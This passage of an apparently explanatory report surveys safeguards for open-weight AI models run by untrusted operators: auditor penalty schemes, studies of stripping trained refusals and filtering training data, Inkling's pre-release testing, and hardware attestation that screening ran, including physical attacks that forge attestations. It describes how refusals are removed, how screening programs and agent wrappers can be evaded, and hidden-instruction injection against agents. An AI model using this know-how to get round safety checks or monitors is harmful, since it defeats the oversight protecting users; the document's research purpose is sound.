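Kroehl's system also carries an operator's violations over to any new agent the operator registers, which would restore much of V. An operator able to register as someone else may still escape its record, because the system could not link the new agent to it. Kroehl's company runs the system, which had only dozens of registered agents when he described it. He says its defences against false identities have not been tested under attack.

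Huang and colleagues use penalties to improve the judging. Their auditors commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, and verdicts require about two thirds of the voting weight. An auditor who votes with the consensus earns a reward. One who votes against it may lose part of a deposit, with a probability that rises as the auditor's reputation r falls:

chance of a penalty = 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − r).

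In the paper's example, the reward is 6 units and the penalty 8. An honest auditor who errs 30% of the time earns 3 units per vote on average, even at the highest penalty rate of 50%. An auditor who always votes against the consensus loses 4. Careless or hostile auditing therefore costs money, provided that most of the other auditors are honest and competent.

The scheme treats agreement as correctness, so an auditor who reports a subtle harm that most others overlook risks a penalty. An auditor can also vote honestly nearly all the time and sell an occasional false vote. By the same figures, a false vote costs the auditor 7 units on average, the 3 it would have earned plus the 4 it loses, so a larger bribe would leave the auditor better off. The scheme by itself penalises only auditors, not nodes that skip screening.

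Expert judgement is also expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that each human check costs $1 to $10 and takes minutes to hours. Having three experts review 1% of jobs would add 3 to 30 cents to the average cost of every job, compared with the one cent an operator might save by skipping the screening. Checks by AI models cost 1 to 10 cents and take seconds, so auditing more jobs is feasible. However, an operator could study such a model to learn what it misses.

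The design by Chishti and colleagues comes closest of these to acting before harm occurs. It uses an agent's record to decide which jobs and data the agent may receive, so a network could reserve sensitive requests for nodes with a strong screening record. The clinic would benefit because it would mark its questions as medical. But the fraudster can avoid the restriction by describing the bank letters as ordinary office correspondence or by taking the order directly to the operator.

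## Tests of safeguards built into open weights

Operators can run a model without a screening program, but not without its weights. A developer might therefore put the safeguard in the weights, so an operator would have to alter the model to remove it. Developers can train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, and some add further training meant to make the refusal hard to undo. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

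Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo such a safeguard. Researchers usually measure it by attacking their own models. They retrain a model until the safeguard fails and count the steps (small adjustments of the weights), tokens of text or hours of computing this took. A weak attack makes any defence look strong, so the results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

### Trained refusal

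*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes a May 2026 test in which the newspaper removed the trained refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The test was part of an investigation with the AI security company Alice. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, but the test did not show whether the answers were accurate.

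Accuracy matters because altering a model can also damage it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights). They altered each model in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each. To exclude badly damaged models, they kept the most harmful result among the versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

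All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of trials, where one with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. The limit on lost ability was important because, without it, the version of one model that scored as most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on the general test and would probably have been of little use to anyone.

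Retraining on harmless data also weakened refusals. One undefended Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result in both cases, so a careless operator would probably do less damage than the 0.35 suggests.

### Training meant to resist alteration

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a training method in which a simulated attacker repeatedly retrains the model and the developer adjusts the weights so that these attempts achieve less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues on the durability of such safeguards, along with a later study, as finding that TAR struggled to withstand retraining, made models less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities.

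Tests by Hossain and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested a Llama model that TAR's developers had already treated. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the untreated model's, but its score on the general test was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the untreated model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The untreated model is also available to download, so an operator has little reason to accept such a loss.

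Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores below 0.1, yet the harmful-answer score averaged at least 0.70 after deliberate attacks.

Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Booster, a defence the researchers had tuned against this attack, reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned in this way still left a score of at least 0.82. Such training might therefore help when an operator's data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it did little against someone determined to remove the safeguard.

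Developers of these defences have often reported much better results than other teams have found. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred when other teams attacked them.

### Leaving knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to recover it, whereas an attacker must teach the material to a model that never learned it.

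O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, with the aim that they lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They had another model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. Their stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8% to 9% of the collection. A more selective version, used in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

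To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general ability.

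The researchers then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards had been added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtering therefore works well when the operator is careless, because the model has no hidden knowledge for harmless retraining to revive.

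Ten thousand steps of retraining would cost an attacker about $50, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which treats that many steps as enough to recover the lost performance. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model.

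Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also ran their own experiment on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on data with all viral proteins filtered out. As model size increased, the filtered models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' predictions did. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

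Retraining the largest model on the missing data restored its performance and cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But that trend is based on a single training run for each model, and the tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

The dollar figures exclude the cost of finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to control access to the data or the models. If the data were restricted, someone other than the operator could withhold it.

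### Filtering more finely

Deleting whole documents from the training data removes harmless text along with dangerous text, and misses dangerous passages in ordinary documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

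Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the gap was about 30-fold. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The 7,000-fold gap reflects how little medicine the model learned in training, not how hard it would be for an attacker to teach it afterwards. They found filtering about ten times as robust against retraining as a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

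Some researchers worry that a model without dangerous knowledge will not recognise a dangerous request. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that such models could be "naive" about malicious use. Rathi and Radford tested a version of this concern by training their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered models learned to refuse them better than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford note that earlier studies of toxic language had found the reverse, so the effect may depend on what the developer removes.

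In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained on some of the deleted medical documents, but to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical retraining each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, knowledge suppressed afterwards | Documents filtered, knowledge suppressed during training |
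|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression during training made the attack about 20 times as long as document filtering alone did. The advantage grew with every increase in model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text the model had seen in training.

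In this table, filtering alone fails after about 100,000 tokens, whereas the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted hundreds of millions. The models differed in size and subject, but the different measures probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict the next words of medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models with factual questions. A model might learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns much medicine. Consistent with this, when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past that point, the largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

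### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read the answers in the abstracts, even though they had never learned them. On a node, the user could paste in such a passage, or the operator's serving program could look it up and add it.

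O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Models with both safeguards were much worse at using the abstracts. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with a supplied passage.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for the information could read it without the model. That argument is strongest when one easily found text states the answer outright, and weaker if the person needs help understanding the material or combining several sources. Their test didn't measure either kind of help.

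They also tried teaching the models false information about the subject, hoping to make the correct information harder to learn. This slowed retraining slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Filtering also does not prevent harms that need no specialised knowledge. A model can forge a bank's letters with the same skills it needs to write honest business letters, so a developer cannot remove those skills without ruining the model for nearly everyone. Medical knowledge poses a milder version of the problem, because the experiments treat it as something to remove but the user with the medical question depends on it.

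### Testing Inkling before its release

Since operators can remove refusals, developers need to know what a model can do without them. The AI company Thinking Machines faced this question with Inkling, a model whose weights it published on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. Even the compressed version needs at least four of the most powerful GPUs, so its operators are more likely to be firms than people at home.

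Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the unaltered model with eight others. On a common set of harmful requests, Inkling's safety score was 98.6%, and the others scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. Scores varied more on a harder test with adversarial requests. Inkling scored 78.0%, slightly above the best of the five other open-weight models, while the closed models ranged from 65.2% to 96.0%. Such scores describe how a model responds to users on a node whose operator has not modified the weights.

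The company therefore also tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do in hacking, chemistry, biology, and nuclear and radiological matters. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that four outside organisations also examined the model before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

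Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison does not show that Inkling is harmless. Under such a standard, each more capable open model raises the baseline risk for judging the next one.

Inkling still complied with some harmful requests when users presented them indirectly or as role-play. Thinking Machines advises anyone deploying Inkling to add a separate program that checks inputs and outputs, but operators can leave that program out.

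Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence in later models. It bases this hope on experiments by others, including *Deep Ignorance*, not on tests of Inkling. It calls whether this can be done an open research question, because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by reasoning, and dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with ordinary technical knowledge to be separated.

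There is some evidence on both points, all from much smaller models. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues did not readily make up for missing virus families by learning from other proteins, but they cannot reason through a problem the way a large language model might. On overlap, Glarou and Jaggi compared their largest suppressed model with an unfiltered one at predicting correct exam answers. The suppressed model's error was higher by 4.09 in medicine, 0.59 in biology and 0.16 in other subjects. Suppression therefore largely separated medicine from the other subjects, but it did some damage to biology.

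A developer might also want to keep the dangerous knowledge available to trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part from the published copy and keep a complete version under its own control.

### Altered models in circulation

The experiments measure what it takes to alter a model, but an operator can also download a copy that someone else has altered. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated" in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News. CBS News later found more than 8,000. The developer of one removal tool claimed in the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that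 he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The counts show that altered models are easy to find and that interest in them has grown quickly. They are a poor measure of how many people use these models, because one original model can have many altered versions, and one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly. A label also doesn't indicate how well a model works, and some of the altered models that Hossain and colleagues produced had lost most of their general ability.

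Download counts also don't show what people do with the models. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that models without refusals help with security research and with catching criminals. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre said that police might use them to simulate attacks. NPR also reported that a user in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. These anecdotes show that some people want the models for harmful purposes, but not how often those people succeed or whether they could have succeeded without the models.

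Better download statistics would not settle this, because they don't count requests to the models. A small number of downloads would not be reassuring, because one operator can serve thousands of customers with a single altered copy if it works well.

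## Prototypes that prove a safety check ran

Remote attestation can give the user with the medical question some evidence that a screening program ran on the answer, provided the operator runs the node's software inside a TEE. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for this purpose.

### From loading to verification

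Applied to the medical question, their procedure has six steps.

1. Load. The operator starts a program inside a TEE. The program's source code is public and includes the screening.
2. Measure. As the program loads, the platform computes its measurement, m, and keeps it where the operator cannot change it.
3. Run. The program passes the user's question, x, to the model, applies the screening and produces an answer, r.
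4. Bind. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), a short value that changes if anyone alters the question or the answer.
5. Sign. The program hands d to the platform, which puts m and d into one document and signs it with a key that the operator cannot read.
6. Verify. The user's software checks the signature, compares m with a measurement computed from the public source code, and recomputes d from the question it sent and the answer it received.

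A valid signature shows that a genuine platform issued the document and that nobody has changed it since. Certificates link the signing key to the company behind the platform, such as Intel or Amazon Web Services (AWS). If m matches, the platform loaded the public program unmodified, and if d matches, the document belongs to this question and answer.

The platform signs whatever d it receives, so a program could submit the hash of an unscreened answer. The user can rely on d only because m identifies the program and anyone can read its code to confirm that it screens an answer before submitting the hash.

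*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) into a TEE. The processor first writes a report and seals it with a secret key, which shows that the report came from that processor. A separate protected program then checks the seal and signs the report in a form that outsiders can verify. If a GPU runs the model, it issues its own signed statement that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in protected mode. Without that statement, the verifier would not know whether the model's computation had left the protected area.

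A verifier can also send a random number, called a nonce, that must appear in the signed data. This prevents an operator from passing off an old attestation as a new one.

### Testing a proof of screening

Jin and colleagues built their prototype around OpenClaw, an open-source software agent. A wrapper program contains the screening and controls the agent's only connection to a language model, so it can check every input, output and tool call. The platform measures the wrapper, and the operator then supplies its own agent, including its private instructions, as a secret input. The operator can therefore prove that screening ran without publishing the instructions that distinguish its service.

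The wrapper ran in a Nitro Enclave, the form of TEE that AWS rents out. To test the verification, the researchers changed a line of the screening code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. The trials confirm that the software was set up correctly, but they did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

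The agent ran more slowly inside the enclave. On ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, screening took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and producing a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Jin and colleagues report an average added latency of 34%, which matches the mean of these two measurements. The mean is about 30% if two measurements from a fact-checking test are included. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds more and checking it took about 5, so a person in a chat would hardly notice either delay.

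The enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine able to run the same agent. It cost much more because an enclave must keep its whole software system in memory, which requires a bigger machine. For a node that handles 100 requests an hour, the extra cost is about 0.2 cents per request. A paid service can afford that, but it gives an operator who wants to cut costs one more reason to offer proof only to customers who ask for it.

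The screening program was Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of unsafe items, so about 46% would pass, each with a valid proof that screening had taken place. About 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. A second screening program, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of non-factual answers but accepted 61% of factual ones. Jin and colleagues were not trying to improve screening, and an operator could put a better program in the wrapper. They warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

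Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter, a routing service, and acted on the verdict that came back. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but the user has to trust OpenRouter that the verdict came from Llama Guard. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper verify the service's certificate, which would prove that it had reached the real OpenRouter but not what OpenRouter did with the text. An operator could remove the need to trust OpenRouter by running the screening model inside the TEE, but this would require more protected memory or a protected GPU.

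The agent's own model, GPT-5.1, also ran elsewhere, so the prototype could use a cheap machine without a GPU. The machine's hourly cost is a poor guide to the cost of running a large model under protection on an open-weight node.

A dishonest operator has other ways around the screening. Because the program must be public, the operator can study it and write instructions that lead the agent to phrase bad advice in ways the program misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. An agent that can execute commands inside the enclave might also find a flaw in the wrapper and bypass the screening. Jin and colleagues propose accepting only text instructions from the operator, not executable code.

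An operator can also misuse an attested answer if the signed data omits the question. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency and requested an attested answer. The signed data contained the answer but not the question. An operator using that version could attach an attested answer about an adult's dose to a parent's question about a child's dose.

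In all these tests, the operator rented hardware from AWS, which also controlled the signing keys. The results therefore don't show whether a proof still holds when the operator keeps the machine at home. Six of the seven authors also work at Sahara AI, which published the code, and the paper argues that such proofs will bring honest developers more customers.

### Attesting a test result, a model's history or an agent's steps

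A clinic might care more about whether the model had passed a safety test than about one screening run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attest a past test result and tie later answers to it. The model's developer sends encrypted weights to a new enclave, and an auditor sends it encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a request, another enclave loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the logged one, and signs the answer together with the score.

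Neither party sees the other's material. The auditor cannot copy the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the test questions.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on AWS processors without a GPU, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The prototype would take nearly three minutes to produce a 300-token answer to the medical question. For 100,000 tokens, the cost was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of about 2 times compared with ordinary processors and 21.7 times compared with a GPU. However, 21.7 matches the ratio between the cost of the processors without an enclave and the cost of the GPU. At these prices, the enclave cost nearly 50 times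 as much as the GPU.

A test score is also an average. On ToxicChat, the enclave's model gave toxic outputs in 2.4% of cases. A user with a signed answer would know that figure, but not whether that particular answer was toxic. Nokia Bell Labs and a company called Light Squares supported one of the paper's four authors.

The system from Chantasantitam and colleagues can produce a signed statement for each operation on a model, including data preparation, training, retraining, compression, testing and answering. Each statement links the hashes of the operation's inputs to the hashes of its outputs, so a verifier can join several statements into a chain that shows how the model was made. A developer could attest that it ran a particular filter to remove dangerous material from its training data, then trained on what remained. A node could attest that its answer came from the resulting weights.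 The user would then know that the node was not running an altered copy, but would not know how much dangerous material the filter had missed.

Training data posed a technical problem because it is often too large for the protected memory. It stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could swap records after the system had hashed them. The researchers therefore hash each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system multiplies the hashes together instead:

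h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n),

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number. A product is the same in any order. The second number in each bracket is the record's position, which exposes an operator who swaps two records.

This slowed short operations proportionally more than long ones. Training a small language model took 425 minutes instead of 401, while preparing a sample of the data took 379 seconds instead of 236. A single answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system first had to hash the weights. In a session of 50 prompts, it hashed the weights only once, so the total rose only from 227 seconds to 256. Across three models, the extra work accounted for 46% to 66% of the total time for a single prompt but only 4% to 11% for a session.

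The researchers also used a protocol analysis program to search for ways to forge or reuse a statement, and it found none. That analysis assumes that the hardware works as Intel and NVIDIA intend, and it does not cover physical attacks.

An agent that reads web pages and sends emails can do harm while it is working on an answer. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) attest each step of the agent's work in *KNOX*. They designed the system for regulators who test AI products before release, and took the idea of a reference monitor from the Air Force's computers of the 1970s.

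Suppose a clinic asks an agent to fetch a patient's test results and send them to an insurer. Before the agent starts, a separate planning model turns the request into a manifest, which lists the expected actions in order, the operating-system functions they need, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. If a document the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to email the results to a marketing firm, that email will not match the manifest, so the monitor will block it.

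The monitor records every action, allowed or blocked, in a chain of hashes. Each link combines the previous link with the action's number in the sequence and the hash of its content:

new link = Hash(previous link, number, hash of action).

Changing, removing or reordering any action changes the last link, so the hardware only needs to sign a summary containing that link and the record's overall structure, and several regulators can check the record independently.

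Duddu and colleagues tested the system on simulated tasks in which the tools returned placeholder results. The exact checks, such as comparing an action with the manifest, blocked every deviation without blocking any permitted action. Checking compliance with privacy law requires judgement, so they used a language model for it. The model blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents tested, but only 81.8% of the third agent's. It allowed 90% to 96% of lawful disclosures.

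Some forbidden actions happen inside a tool, where the monitor cannot detect them. In a test of 100 forbidden calls to the operating system, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding filters in the operating system stopped the rest. The hardware's statement does not directly prove that those filters are installed, and Duddu and colleagues leave that proof to future work. The attestation added less than 1% to the running time, on top of the TEE's own overhead.

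The manifest comes from the user's own request, which suits a clinic worried about hidden instructions. But a fraudster who asks for forged bank letters would get a manifest that permits writing them. Only the legal check might stop the request, and in these tests it covered two privacy laws but not fraud.

### The cost of protecting a GPU

Nearly all useful open-weight models need GPUs, so the overhead of protecting GPUs matters more than the overhead of an enclave without one. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times on protected GPUs, but more recent measurements are far lower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. The machine had eight Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX.

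| Work on the protected GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | about 1% to 3% |
| Answering requests, unmodified standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Most of the avoidable loss comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection because it travels through an encrypted channel. The added time for each step of producing text is roughly

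number of commands × 12 microseconds.

One common serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which adds an estimated 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, so the estimate accounts for nearly all of the increase. Bundling many commands into one avoids most of this delay. Another serving program lost 34% to 39% because protection forced the GPU to wait while the processor collected each new token. A modified version reduced the loss on a single GPU to around 1%.

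When a model is spread over several GPUs, the traffic between them needs encryption too. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Bundling commands does not remove the delay from encrypting this traffic, and that delay causes most of the slowdown in training.

Speed is therefore a weak reason for a well-run firm to refuse attestation, at least on this hardware. An operator who keeps the standard software could still lose a third of its output and decide against attestation. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes, and they assumed the protection was secure. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers believe this kind of protection has little effect on speed.

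### Releasing a key only to an attested machine

In all these prototypes, the verifier receives evidence and then decides what to do. A network can make the decision automatic by withholding something the node needs until attestation succeeds. Targon, a permissionless network run by Manifold Labs, withholds the key to the node's disk. *DECENTRALIZED COMPUTE ON UNTRUSTED HARDWARE USING INTEL® TDX AND ENCRYPTED CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. Four of its authors work at Manifold Labs and the other two at Intel, which sells the processors and runs the service that verifies them.

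A hardware provider first asks Targon for a virtual machine. A service called the Image Gateway copies a standard disk, adds Targon's software and encrypts the copy with a new random key. It also computes the measurement the machine should have if nobody tampers with its start-up software. The expected measurement and the disk key go to a key broker, a server that releases keys under set conditions.

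The provider then downloads the disk and starts the machine. A small start-up program runs before the main operating system, obtains a signed attestation from the processor and sends it to the key broker. The broker passes it to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and compares the reported measurement with the expected one. If both checks succeed, the broker releases the key in a form that only this virtual machine can use, and the disk unlocks. If the provider has changed the firmware, the core of the operating system or the start-up program, the measurement will differ and the disk will stay locked.

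At the first successful attestation, the broker also ties the virtual machine to the provider's Internet address. This makes it harder to run a copy of the disk somewhere else. But honest providers whose address changes permanently lose access to their virtual machine and must request a new one.

The machine repeats attestation about every 72 minutes while it runs. One of the network's validators sends it a nonce, and the machine obtains a signed report from its GPUs and places both in a new attestation from the processor. If a machine fails, the network stops giving it work and moves its tasks to other machines. Validators also calculate each provider's share of the payments, so a provider has to stay attested to keep earning.

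Anyone with suitable hardware can join without revealing who they are, but the network depends on several central parties. Targon's gateway builds every disk, and its key broker holds every key and determines which nodes pass. Targon also runs Tower, which sets the size of the payment pool and the target prices, and the control system that assigns work to nodes. Everyone also relies on Intel's verification service and NVIDIA's attestation of the GPUs.

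Using several validators does not remove this dependence. Validators cannot access Intel's service directly and must forward each attestation to Targon's broker, so they all rely on the same result. Customers cannot yet verify a node themselves and must trust Targon that the checks succeeded. Patidar and colleagues list customer verification as future work.

Targon built the system to protect customers' data from hardware owners, and its paper does not mention safety screening. The company could add a screening program to the measured start-up software, and a provider who removed it would lose the disk key. This would enforce screening on providers in this network, including those who would rather avoid the extra computation.

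However, customers who rent a whole machine bring their own software, and Targon's current checks cover the machine but not what customers do on it. A fraudster could rent one and run an altered model that writes bank letters. The encryption that protects the clinic's records would also prevent the machine's owner, who might otherwise have noticed, from reading the letters.

### What a verifier can conclude

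Duddu and colleagues explain that an Intel attestation covers the state in which the virtual machine started, plus anything its software deliberately adds to the record later. A new attestation every 72 minutes shows that a properly started machine is still running in protected mode. But however often the attestation is renewed, the measurement may stay the same if an attacker exploits a flaw and changes a program in memory.

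Attestation also covers one machine at a time. An operator can give clinics genuine attestations from a node that runs screening, while serving everyone else from an ordinary machine that runs the same open weights without screening.

| Matter | What a valid attestation shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Program identity | The platform loaded the program with the reported measurement. | That the program has no flaws, or that outside services and unmeasured instructions are trustworthy. |
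| A particular answer | The measured program handled this question and answer, if the signed data include both. | Which question the answer belongs to, if the signed data include only the answer. |
| Screening quality | The measured code carried out its screening step. | That the verdict was right. In the test by Jin and colleagues, 46% of unsafe items would have passed. |
| Later changes | The software was unmodified when it started. Renewal shows that the machine is still in protected mode. | Changes made in memory since then, unless the software records them. |
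| Copies elsewhere | Nothing beyond the attested machine. | Whether the operator or anyone else runs the same weights without screening. |

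## Whether attestation holds when the operator has the hardware

A user's software that accepts an attestation relies on three claims: the program is isolated from the machine's other software (isolation), it is the expected program (measurement), and no one with physical access to the machine will tamper with it (custody).

Standard attestation covers isolation and measurement, which the chipmaker vouches for, but not custody, meaning who physically holds the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), draws this distinction. Google, for example, publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. Anyone with a suitable server can run that firmware in a basement, and the resulting attestation looks the same as one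 from a Google data centre.

Before 2025, one could argue that there was no need to prove separately who held the hardware, because it was supposed to keep its signing keys secret even from its owner.

### False attestations and the chipmakers' position

In September and October 2025, researchers with physical possession of a server and about $1,000 of equipment produced false attestations that passed standard verification. A false attestation can contain the measurement of a screening program that the node never loaded, so the user's software would find a valid signature and the right measurement and accept the node's answer.

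An operator who saves one cent per job by skipping the screening would recover $1,000 after 100,000 jobs, which would take about six weeks at 100 jobs an hour. This estimate leaves out skill and labour, which may still deter someone running one small node for a little money.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) relayed a report that the October attack defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's inclusion matters because AI nodes depend on GPUs.

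Intel (2025) responded to the research in *TEE.fail* on 28 October, saying that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. Its notice covers 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6. AMD (2025) said on the same day, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, that it planned no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its counterpart to Intel's TDX. AMD's bulletin describes a loss of confidentiality and does not mention false attestations. AMD gave the same answer to another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

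"Out of scope" means that the companies never promised protection against such attacks. Rezabek and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, pointed out this exclusion in June, before the attacks became public. They concluded that users must trust a protected machine's location, and that attestation gives no details about it.

Chipmakers can fix some physical weaknesses with an update. In December 2025, AMD released new firmware for a different flaw that also requires physical access and falls outside its threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). The weakness behind the false attestations is in the circuits that encrypt memory, which no update can change. Fixing it requires redesigning those circuits, according to Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026). An earlier Intel design for consumer processors resisted this class of attack,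 but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even if one arrives, servers already in use will keep the weakness.

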